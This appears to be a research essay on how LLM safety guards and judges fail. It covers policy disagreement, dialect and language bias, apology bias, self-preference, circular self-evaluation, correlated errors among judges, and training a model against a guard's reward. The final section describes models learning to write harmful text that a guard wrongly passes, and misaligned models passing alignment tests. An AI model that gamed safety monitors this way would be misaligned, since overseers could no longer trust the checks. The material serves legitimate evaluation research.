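*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks where to find resources on self-harm. The paper's main policy counts the request as safe because it seeks neutral information, while a stricter version counts any mention of self-harm as unsafe. Both policies are reasonable, since the first suits a general chatbot and a school might choose the second so that a counsellor sees every such message. A guard that flags the request is wrong only under the first policy, so nobody can call the flag an error until the operator has chosen a policy.

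If the operator chooses the first policy and the guard still flags the request, the error may be random. On borderline items, tiny differences in wording or computation can change the verdict in either direction, and over many items these errors largely cancel out. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 LLM judges which of two responses was safer, then repeated the test. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its choices, but the share of comparisons each model won moved by only about half a percentage point.

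A guard that flags most harmless questions about self-harm is biased, and a larger test will not remove the bias. Suppose 10% of a system's responses are unsafe, but a biased guard flags 16% on average. With 100 responses, the margin of error is about 7 points, so a result of 16% is still consistent with the true rate. With 10,000 responses, the margin shrinks to 0.7 points, and the tester would wrongly rule out the true rate.

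Some guards lean one way on nearly everything. In *Safety-Flag*, which also tested general-purpose models as moderators, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones. A different threshold can reduce a lean of this sort. It is harder to fix a lean that depends on the content, because one threshold rarely suits every kind. For content of kind k with base rate bₖ, the share that the guard flags is

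flaggedₖ = sensitivityₖ × bₖ + (1 − specificityₖ) × (1 − bₖ)

If sensitivity and specificity differ between kinds of content, two systems with the same base rate can get different scores.

### Strict and loose modes

Qwen3Guard tries to separate policy disagreement from error by using a "controversial" label for content that strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares versions of the 4-billion-parameter model trained with and without this label. The table shows their F1 scores on two collections of prompts.

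| Version | Aegis | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| No "controversial" label | 86.1 | 71.1 |
| Strict mode | 90.9 | 66.2 |
| Loose mode | 75.3 | 80.9 |

Strict mode scores 15.6 F1 points higher than loose mode on Aegis but 14.7 points lower on ToxicChat. Neither mode is more accurate in general, because F1 measures agreement with each dataset's labels, and the people who labelled Aegis applied a stricter policy than those who labelled ToxicChat.

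This effect can lower a guard's F1 by 20 points even if the guard classifies every prompt correctly. Suppose it sorts a set of prompts into 100 unsafe, 50 controversial and the rest safe. If the benchmark counts controversial prompts as unsafe, strict mode scores 100, but loose mode finds only 100 of the 150 unsafe prompts, so its F1 is 80. If the benchmark counts them as safe, loose mode scores 100, and strict mode's 50 extra flags reduce its F1 to 80.

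Having two modes can also inflate a guard's scores in comparisons. The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for its largest model on seven sets of English prompts, using whichever mode scored better on each set. An operator usually has to pick one mode in advance, and the average is then 86.2 in strict mode or 86.3 in loose mode, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival guard.

The Qwen team found that benchmarks disagree more about prompts than about responses. The team suggests that some dataset creators allow borderline prompts because they expect the main model to answer safely, while others prefer to block those prompts. The team also found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made the guard pass some borderline items it had previously flagged. A developer can therefore set a guard's policy through the training mix without writing that policy down.

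### When a new policy changes few verdicts

A written policy settles a disagreement only if the guard follows it. Alloula and colleagues tested this with 13 judges, including three guards (Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard). They used 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and 194 English prompts about slang and events from after July 2024, close to when many of the judges' training data ends.

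One experiment added a short explanation of the unfamiliar term or event to each prompt. This raised the average F1 on the English prompts by 0.06, or about 10%. It didn't consistently help on the multilingual prompts, where the judges' verdicts stayed the same on more than 70% of items. An unchanged verdict is often correct, since the explanation does not change the true label and many of the judges could probably already interpret the regional terms. Verdicts changed more often on prompts with rare words, where an explanation could help more.

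Another experiment changed the policy. Alloula and colleagues define a judge's steerability as the share of verdicts that change when a new policy s′ replaces the original policy s:

steerability = (1/N) Σ 1{f(xᵢ | s′) ≠ f(xᵢ | s)}

Here f(xᵢ | s) is the verdict on prompt xᵢ under policy s, and each term is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 otherwise. One new policy classified all mentions of self-harm as safe and all mentions of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified any mention of a listed harm as unsafe, even in neutral information. On the multilingual prompts, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did.

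Removing the policy changed average accuracy by no more than 0.02. A judge that scores well on a conventional policy may therefore not have used the policy, because its training could have led it to the same labels.

When the researchers wrote an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, most judges applied it with over 95% accuracy to texts about sports and school subjects, so their bias was not simply a failure to follow instructions. Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did much worse, which suggests that training a model as a guard can make its definition of "unsafe" harder to change. Among the guards, the exception was gpt-oss-safeguard, which also improved when Liao and colleagues gave it a policy for AI companions.

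The word "unsafe" seems to cause part of the difficulty. When the researchers asked for "category 1" or "category 2" without mentioning safety, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often under the new policies, but the extra changes were not always correct. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 57.5% to 68.1% on the multilingual prompts under the policy on self-harm and sexual content. Under the policy against any mention of harm, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4% when the judges labelled responses, which is no better than guessing.

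This rigidity matters for an operator that uses one policy file for both its test and its filter. Suppose the operator tightens its rule on self-harm, but the guard keeps applying the old one. The test score barely changes, so the operator concludes that its chatbot already met the new rule. Meanwhile, the filter still passes content that the new rule forbids. Choosing the judge that agrees best with human labels would not prevent this, because Alloula and colleagues found no reliable link between agreement and steerability. However, a highly steerable judge can also follow misleading instructions.

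### Languages

The Qwen team also compared guards on RTP-LX, a set of prompts in 40 languages. The table shows F1 for a selection.

| Guard | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.3 | 41.5 | 17.3 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 95.4 | 78.1 | 34.9 | 21.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 48.3 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 92.1 | 88.9 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

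If all of WildGuard's Arabic flags were correct, an F1 of 17.3 would mean that it caught only about 9% of the harmful prompts. An operator that chose WildGuard for its English score would then have very little protection in Arabic. The gap between English and Arabic is smaller when WildGuard classifies responses, with F1 scores of 74.5 and 44.4 on a different test. Llama Guard 3 has almost no language gap on RTP-LX, but only because its score is low in all four languages.

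A low score in another language can also reflect a different policy. On Chinese prompts, WildGuard scores 82.0 on a translation of its own test set but 17.8 on Qwen's in-house set about politically sensitive topics. WildGuard can evidently classify Chinese text, so the low score probably has more to do with what the Qwen team counts as unsafe than with the language.

### Dialects and identity terms

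Bias can also occur within a language. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, studied filters that check the descriptions users give to image generators. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless descriptions in five English dialects. The table shows how two filters responded, OpenAI's moderation service and a small open classifier called NSFW-T.

| Dialect | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's service |
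|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in Standard American English. OpenAI's service almost never flagged harmless prompts in any dialect, but it missed more harmful ones in African American and Jamaican English. The type of error can therefore differ between filters, even for the same dialect.

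To check whether the filters were reacting to unusual text in general, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they were as far from the originals, on a numerical similarity measure, as the dialect versions were. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point.

The likely cause is training data. A classifier trained only on Standard American English averaged 95.0% accuracy, but 68.2% on the worst-served group. When the dialects made up 1% of the training data, the gap in false positives almost disappeared. Real speakers may benefit less from this fix, because GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect text for both training and testing, and no native speakers checked it.

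Older toxicity classifiers had similar problems. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The classifiers had learned this bias from human labels. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive. Human labels can therefore contain the same bias that a tester wants to measure.

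Names for social groups can cause the same error. If a word such as "gay" or "Muslim" appears mostly in abusive training examples, a classifier may treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (Sturman, Joshi et al., 2024) measured this by swapping the identity group in otherwise identical text and comparing the scores. Processing the classifier's output reduced the differences with little loss of accuracy.

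### Apologies

The style of a response can also bias a judge. Judges missed more harm, for example, when responses were turned into stories. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested smaller changes. In one experiment, they added an opening to a response, in which the chatbot apologized and said it could not respond, and left the rest unchanged. They then asked each judge whether the original or the apologetic version was safer. The correct answer was a tie, because the apology removed none of the harmful content.

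Nine of the 11 judges clearly favoured the apologetic version. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic version's win rate was 97 percentage points higher than the original's. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R favoured the original by 49 points.

Real tests seldom compare a response with a copy of itself, so the researchers also compared responses from different models and added apologies to one model's responses. This raised that model's win rate by up to 15 points, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models. A model that often apologises before it complies could therefore look safer than a blunt one that is no more harmful.

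Agreement with human annotators did not reveal the problem, because safe responses often contain apologies and a judge can match many human labels by reacting to the apology instead of the content. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried panels of judges, including one whose members had opposing biases. That panel was more robust than most single judges, but apologies still affected its judgments.

These were general-purpose models comparing two responses, whereas a guard usually labels one at a time, so the effect may differ in size for guards. But if an apology lowers the harm score from a guard used as a live filter, harmful text that follows the apology is more likely to reach the user.

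### Preference for a judge's own model family

Judges also tend to favour responses from related models, but this bias is difficult to measure because those responses may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a judge's scores with outside "gold" judgments of quality.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, instead compared different judges' opinions of the same responses. They used four model families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, and collected 9,312 judgments of general quality. If P(j, c) is the average support that judge family j gives to responses from family c, the preference of family f for its own responses is

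preference = P(f, f) − (1/3) Σ P(j, f), summed over the other three judge families j

For example, the Yi judge gave Yi's responses an average of 0.497 and the other judges gave them 0.421, a preference of 7.6 percentage points. Comparing the Yi judge's support for Yi with its support for the other families shows almost no preference, because Yi's responses were the weakest of the four and their low quality hid the bias. When each judge is instead compared with the other judges on its own family's responses, all four favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

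Familiarity may explain much of this preference. A judge assigned about twice the probability per token to text from its own family as to text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues took this into account, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. Not all models favour their own text. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, while some older Claude models showed almost no bias and Llama 3 8B rated its own responses lower than expected.

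*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests models' safety with 500 prompts about risks to children. Its three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were also among the models tested. Across 7,489 individual verdicts, the odds that a judge called a response unacceptable were about 30% lower when the response came from a model in the judge's own family. This estimate adjusts for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. If other judges would reject a response 30% of the time, a judge from the same family as the model that wrote it would reject it about 23% of the time.

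Krishna-Kumar and colleagues call the effect modest, and it did not substantially change how the models compared. This is reassuring because Claude Opus 4.6 had 70% of the weight in the combined score and one of the lower failure rates. Its failure rate remained relatively low even without it on the panel.

The size of this effect in guards is less clear, because both experiments used general-purpose models as judges. But developers usually build guards from such models, as the Qwen team built Qwen3Guard from Qwen3. An operator that tests a Qwen chatbot with Qwen3Guard should therefore consider that the guard may favor responses from its own model family.

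### One bias in both jobs

An invented example shows how one bias can affect both testing and filtering. Suppose a guard catches 90% of unsafe text but wrongly flags 2% of harmless text in standard English and 10% in African American English. An operator uses the guard to choose between two chat models, A and B, that each give unsafe responses 3% of the time. Model A always answers in standard English. Model B matches the user's dialect, so half of its test responses are in African American English.

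The guard flags 4.6% of A's responses and 8.5% of B's. The operator chooses A as the safer model, although the two are equally safe, and rejects B, which some users might have preferred.

The operator then uses the same guard to filter users' messages. If its error rates are the same for messages, the guard blocks harmless messages from speakers of African American English five times as often as harmless messages from other users. Testing A's responses again would not reveal this, because A never writes in the dialect.

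Running the guard over the message log would not help either. If 1% of messages from each group are truly unsafe, the guard flags 10.8% of messages in African American English and 2.9% of the others. This analysis counts every wrongly blocked message as unsafe, so the filter appears to make no mistakes, and users who write in African American English appear to send far more harmful content. The operator might then make the filter stricter for them.

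A guard can also miss harm in one language more than in others. If it misses most of the harmful content in Arabic, the operator will see few violations there and may assign fewer human reviewers to Arabic, where they are most needed.

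## When a filter is measured by itself or by a similar model

Measuring a filter with the same classifier that runs it is circular evaluation. If an operator reruns a guard on messages it has already screened, every block will look correct and none of the messages that got through will look harmful, whether or not the guard's original decisions were right.

### Why the count is always zero

Suppose a guard gives each response x a score s(x), and the filter removes every response with a score above a threshold t. Every response that remains has a score of t or less. If a tester now runs the guard over the remaining responses with the same threshold, it flags those with a score above t, and there are none:

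flagged after filtering = number of responses with s(x) ≤ t and s(x) > t = 0

This argument holds regardless of which responses are truly unsafe. It requires only that the guard is given the same text, policy and threshold both times, and that it is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same text the same score.

For example, suppose a system produces 10,000 responses, of which 500 are unsafe, and the guard has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. It flags 450 of the unsafe responses and 190 of the 9,500 safe ones. The filter removes these 640 and leaves 9,360, of which 50 are unsafe. When the same guard scores the remaining responses, it flags none of them. The table compares this guard with three worse ones on the same 10,000 responses.

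| Guard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Removed | Unsafe responses left | Guard's own count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.90 | 0.98 | 640 | 50 of 9,360 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.98 | 340 | 350 of 9,660 (3.6%) | 0 |
| Flags a fixed, arbitrary tenth of all responses | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 (5.0%) | 0 |
| Flags mostly safe responses | 0.02 | 0.90 | 960 | 490 of 9,040 (5.4%) | 0 |

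The last guard removes a larger share of the safe responses than of the unsafe ones, so the unsafe share of what remains rises from 5.0% to 5.4%. The guard still flags none of the remaining responses as unsafe.

Comparing the counts before and after filtering does not help. The unsafe share falls from 6.4% to zero by the good guard's count and from 3.4% to zero by the weak guard's count. Both filters appear to have removed all the harm, and the system with the weak guard appears to have been safer even before filtering.

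Many filters replace a blocked response with a short refusal message instead of deleting it. The count of unsafe responses then stays at zero only if the guard labels these refusal messages safe. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 tended to rate even a blank response unsafe after an unsafe prompt. A guard like that could wrongly flag the filter's refusal messages.

### When the count can rise above zero

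A tester who uses a lower threshold than the filter will find some violations. If the filter uses 0.5 and the test uses 0.2, the test flags every remaining response that scores between the two. If 20 of the 50 unsafe responses and 280 of the safe ones fall in that range, the test reports 300 violations, or 3.2% of what remains. It misses the other 30 unsafe responses because they score below 0.2. The result therefore depends mainly on how many responses score near the filter's threshold. A test with a higher threshold than the filter still reports zero violations.

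Changing the policy between filtering and testing has a similar effect. If an operator filters with Qwen3Guard in loose mode and tests in strict mode, the test flags exactly the responses that the guard labels controversial. This may be useful, but the test still misses harmful responses that the guard labels safe in both modes.

A guard model that filters only prompts can find some of its own failures by checking the system's responses. For example, it might pass a request for a story about a bank clerk, then flag the fraud instructions in the story. Its count leaves out any harm it recognises in neither the prompt nor the response, so if its flags are correct, the true number of failures is at least as high as the count.

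Some guards are not deterministic, and their verdicts on borderline text vary from one reading to the next. If a guard flags a response with probability q each time it reads it, the chance that the filter passes the response and the test then flags it is

q × (1 − q)

The chance that the guard passes a response as the filter and then flags it in the test is zero when q is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when q is 0.5. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 responses have a q of 0.5 and the guard's verdict on all the others is fixed. The filter passes about 100 of the 200, and the test flags about 50 of those. Repeating the test will reveal more of the borderline responses but never an unsafe response that the guard always passes.

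A hosted model's verdicts can also change because the model has changed. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) collected verdicts from LLM judges on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose. In a second run of Claude Haiku 4.5, with slightly different instructions and smaller batches, 81% of the verdicts matched the earlier ones. Yang also requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. An operator in this position could get a count above zero simply because the test and the filter used different models.

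### Definition and enforcement

A count of zero can mean that the filter enforces its definition of unsafe content, that the definition is right, or both. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues used a definition that nobody could dispute. In their "Purple Problem", an output is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple".

Even this rule was hard to enforce through training. After fine-tuning, three open models avoided the word on every ordinary test question. When the researchers added text found by an automated search, the models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. Defences that inspected or rewrote the prompt also failed. A filter that searches the output for the word does enforce the rule perfectly, because it directly applies the rule's definition.

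Kim and colleagues then applied the same idea to a real benchmark, the toxicity test in DecodingTrust, which is a collection of safety tests. The toxicity test counts an output as toxic if Perspective API scores it above 0.5. They used that rule as a filter and replaced each flagged output with a short apology.

| Model | Toxic before filtering | Toxic after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 92.1% | 0.0% |
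| Llama 2 Chat | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 32.0% | 0.0% |

The filter left every model's score unchanged on SQuAD, a set of ordinary reading questions, so it did not get these results by blocking everything. The HarmBench classifier, by contrast, rejected most of the answers. But the zeros would have been the same if Perspective's toxicity ratings had been badly wrong. Kim and colleagues note that Perspective has known failures, and one study they cite found that it overrates the toxicity of German text. A German chatbot with this filter would also score zero, even though the filter would block harmless answers.

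Other benchmarks of the time had the same weakness. Several counted an output as unsafe unless it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a filter that added the phrase to every answer would have scored perfectly.

When a guard grades responses it has already filtered, checking that it finds zero unsafe responses is still useful as a software test. If the guard is deterministic and the text and settings are the same for filtering and grading, a count above zero means something is broken. Perhaps one route through the product skips the filter, or the filter cuts off long responses before the guard reads them. A count of zero shows that the filter runs, but testing whether the guard's definition of "unsafe" is right requires comparing its verdicts with a judgment that does not come from the guard.

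### Who produced each refusal

Even an accurate score for the whole system can give the guard too much credit, because the main model also refuses harmful requests. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how many of a system's refusals came from the guard.

Their method works when a guard checks the prompt first and, if it flags the prompt, returns a fixed refusal message without calling the main model. No blocked prompt can then also produce a refusal by the model, so the tester can count the two separately. The tester first counts the responses that exactly match the guard's message. A second model then labels the remaining responses as refusals or answers. The guard's share is

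share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

The match needs to be exact because a search for similar wording would count some of the main model's refusals as blocks. A tester who runs the system knows the guard's message and can apply the method to saved responses.

Zhang and colleagues used WildGuard with two open models that accept text and images. They varied what the guard read across settings, and used 100 harmful requests for each combination of model and setting.

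| What the guard read | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the user sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

WildGuard reads only text. In a separate experiment with requests in images, it blocked none of the 100 harmful ones and none of the 200 harmless ones. This failure may not show in a safety score that also counts the main model's own refusals. With one of the main models and a text-only guard, the system refused 91 of 100 requests in images, all of them because the main model refused. With a guard that could read images, the system refused all 100, and the guard was responsible for 99 of those refusals.

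A live filter cannot have the information in the last row of the table, because it receives only what the user sends, but a tester can supply that information by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that the reference code they worked from had a single field for the prompt, so it could not distinguish the disguised request from the original. They found similar gaps in other released test code, though they do not claim that these gaps have inflated any published results.

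The share measures which model produced the refusals, not how much harm the guard prevented. If the main model would have refused a prompt anyway, the guard is credited with blocking it but has prevented no additional harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran the system without the guard. The guard lowered the attack success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points when it read the request as sent, and by 38 to 59 points when it read the plain request. A developer who relied on the second test would expect three to six times as much protection as the filter provides.

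### Adding a second judge

Benchmark designers know that a filter can inflate its score by copying the benchmark's judge. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public set of jailbreak tests, prohibits submitted attacks and defences from using the benchmark's judge, to prevent overfitting. MLCommons keeps its evaluator secret for a similar reason. Even with these measures, the filter and the judge may still make the same mistakes.

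In the example, suppose a second judge reads the 9,360 responses that the filter passed, with the same sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.98 but with errors independent of the first guard's. Most importantly, it catches 45 of the 50 unsafe responses that the filter missed. It also wrongly flags about 186 of the 9,310 safe ones, so the reported unsafe share is 2.5% (about 231 of 9,360), well above the true 0.5%. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for that.

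Now suppose the second judge has the same overall accuracy but tends to make the same mistakes as the first guard, so it catches only 10 of the 50 unsafe responses that guard missed. Its sensitivity is 20% on these filtered responses, although it would be 90% on unfiltered ones. If its false alarms overlap to the same degree, it wrongly flags only about 38 of the remaining safe responses, because the filter has already removed the others it would have flagged. Its 48 flags give a measured violation rate of 0.5%, which happens to match the true rate almost exactly, although 38 of the flags are wrong and 40 unsafe responses remain undetected.

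If each judge misses a share m of unsafe items, the chance that both miss the same item is m² when their errors are independent and m when they are identical. It can even be below m² if each judge is unusually good at catching what the other misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the cases in between. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their misses,

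P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

With equal miss rates, this becomes m² + ρ m(1 − m). The table applies it to the example, where m is 0.10.

| Correlation of misses | Missed by both, of 500 unsafe | Found by the second judge, of the filter's 50 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 34 |
| 0.50 | 28 | 22 |
| 0.78 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 |

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a correlated second layer still helps if it blocks anything the first one admits. The same is true of a second judge, but a tester who assumes the judge is independent of the filter will overestimate how much of the filter's missed harm the judge can find.

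### How often judges miss the same harm

A safety check should have blocked 560 of Yang's 1,119 agent actions. Two Claude models each missed 59 of these (10.5%), and 29 (5.2%) were missed by both, so each model caught only 30 of the actions that the other missed. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the 560, and each would have caught about 53 of the other's misses. The correlation between their errors was about 0.43.

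Pairing a judge with a different kind of check worked much better than pairing two judges. Yang also tested a set of 174 rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions. Only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the Claude judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang converts such figures into the number of independent layers that would have the same joint miss rate. Any two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.6 layers, while the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1. Pairing judges from different companies made little difference.

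On actions involving cloud services and other areas they were not written for, the rules missed 53%, so they were not a clear improvement on a second judge. A check can make different errors from the filter and still be too inaccurate to find many of the filter's mistakes.

Yang's judges were general models that assessed actions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked for shared errors among its four judges of harmful text. The researchers measured agreement with a score based on p, the share of judges that call a response harmful:

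agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, the score is 1 when they all agree, about 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers compared the average score with the judges' accuracy on the responses. High agreement did not reliably mean high accuracy. For several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. Averaging the judges' scores did not solve the problem.

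The researchers also collected the hardest cases into a dataset called JudgeStressTest, which contains 971 responses that at most one of the judges classified correctly. To check that these responses were not just hard for the judges used to select them, the researchers held out one judge at a time, chose the hard cases using the other three, and tested the held-out judge. For three of the judges, overall accuracy was between 51% and 59%, but it fell to between 17% and 30% on responses that all the other judges got wrong. When exactly one of the others was right, the held-out judges' accuracy ranged from 34% to 45%.

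A shared tendency to flag too much could produce similarly low figures even if the judges don't misread the same details. Suppose each of the four judges flags a random 75% of responses, whether harmful or harmless. Each is right half the time on balanced data. If three of them are wrong about a response, it is almost certainly harmless, and the fourth judge will also flag it 75% of the time. The fourth judge's accuracy would be about 27% on such responses, and about 38% on those where one of the other three was right, much like the published results. For a tester, a shared tendency to over-flag is as harmful as a shared failure on particular details, because a second judge with the same tendency confirms the first one's mistakes.

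The sample probably exaggerates how much the judges' errors overlap in ordinary use, because StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless response in it. Some of the human labels may also be wrong, and those mistakes would look like errors shared by the judges.

### More capable models, more similar errors

A tester might hope to avoid the problem by choosing a better judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, suggest that this may not work. They start from a measure called error consistency, which asks how often two models are both right or both wrong, compared with chance:

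k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two models that are each 90% accurate would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 90%, then k is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Goel and colleagues extend the measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. With only two labels, such as safe and unsafe, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

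Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models, pairing only models from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers took accuracy into account. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. These were tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the results show a general tendency of language models but don't measure how much the mistakes of any two guards overlap.

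*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) later found the same tendency in a larger analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, whoever made them.

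Panels of judges lose much of their value as a result. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, not the 99.99% that nine independent judges would achieve.

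*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) includes data closer to safety testing. The researchers asked judges to choose between paired responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training. The table shows the results on 300 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
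| Five open models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Six leading models and five open models | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The three leading models came from three companies, yet their errors were the most strongly correlated, and their majority vote was less accurate than the models were individually, on average. The mixed panel had the most independent errors and the most accurate vote. A weaker judge of a different kind may therefore find more of a filter's misses than a stronger judge that resembles the filter, although the gain in this experiment was small.

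### Common models and common labels

Some guards share errors because one was trained from another. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) built two of its guards by training Llama Guard further on NVIDIA's own data. *ThinkGuard* (2025) observes that Aegis Guard behaves much like Llama Guard as a result. At least three of the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* descend from Meta's Llama models: Aegis Guard, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, which is a fine-tuned Llama 2.

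Guards with different base models can still learn from the same model's labels. HarmBench trained its classifier to reproduce GPT-4's judgments, and WildGuard used GPT-4 to label much of its training data. If GPT-4 wrongly labelled some kind of harmful story as safe, both classifiers could have learned the mistake.

Two guards can miss much of the same content even if all they share is the model that labelled their training data. Suppose the labelling model misses 6% of unsafe content and both guards learn to miss exactly that content. Each guard also misses about 4% of the rest, independently of the other. Each guard then misses about 10% overall, as in the earlier example, but both miss the same 6.2% or so instead of 1%. If one is the filter and the other is the judge, the judge finds about 19 of the filter's 50 misses instead of 45. Human labels can cause the same problem if two developers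 train on the same dataset and its annotators made a consistent mistake.

Models with no shared history will also fail together on content that is hard to classify. Yang tried to separate this effect by checking whether other judges had missed the same actions. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the extra joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it, so we cannot tell from the data how much of the overlap comes from similar models. Hossain and colleagues instead used the open models' errors to adjust for difficulty, and the correlation among leading models on the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs fell only from 0.42 to 0.38.

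The evidence on model families is also mixed. Hossain and colleagues expected judges from the same family to share more errors than judges from different families. Same-family judges did so on one dataset but shared fewer errors on another. A tester therefore can't tell from two models' names or developers how much of the filter's missed harm a second judge will find.

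## When a model is trained to satisfy the guard

A guard used as a filter blocks harmful responses after the main model has written them. A developer can also use the guard during training, to teach the main model not to write such responses. This is a form of reinforcement learning, with the guard's verdict as the reward. In each training step, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the guard scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of prompts, the model learns to write whatever the guard accepts, which can include harmful text that the guard wrongly passes.

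If the developer later tests or filters the same model with the same guard, the guard's published error rates may no longer apply, because they were measured on text that nobody had optimised to pass it.

### Choosing a model by its score

A developer who never trains on a guard can still use its score to decide which model to release. An essay on the Alignment Forum, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains why this is safer than training, using a test of whether an AI system is aligned (has the goals its developers intended). Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of the others. If the developer trains one model after another until one passes, the chance that this model is aligned is

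(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 50%

If the developer instead trains a model to pass the test, the essay's estimate stays near 10%, because a misaligned model can learn to pass without becoming aligned. Unlike the 50% estimate, which follows from the numbers, this one depends on the assumption that the test is easy to fool.

In practice, developers rarely stop at the first model that passes. They compare several, keep the highest scorer and use the scores to decide what to try next, so selection also favours the guard's mistakes to some extent. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a limit on how far the simplest kind of selection can go. If someone draws n responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, the distribution of responses moves by at most

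log n − (n − 1)/n

This distance is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is at most 1.4 nats (the unit of KL divergence used here) for the best of 10 and 3.6 nats for the best of 100. The same limit applies to choosing among n models produced by one random training process.

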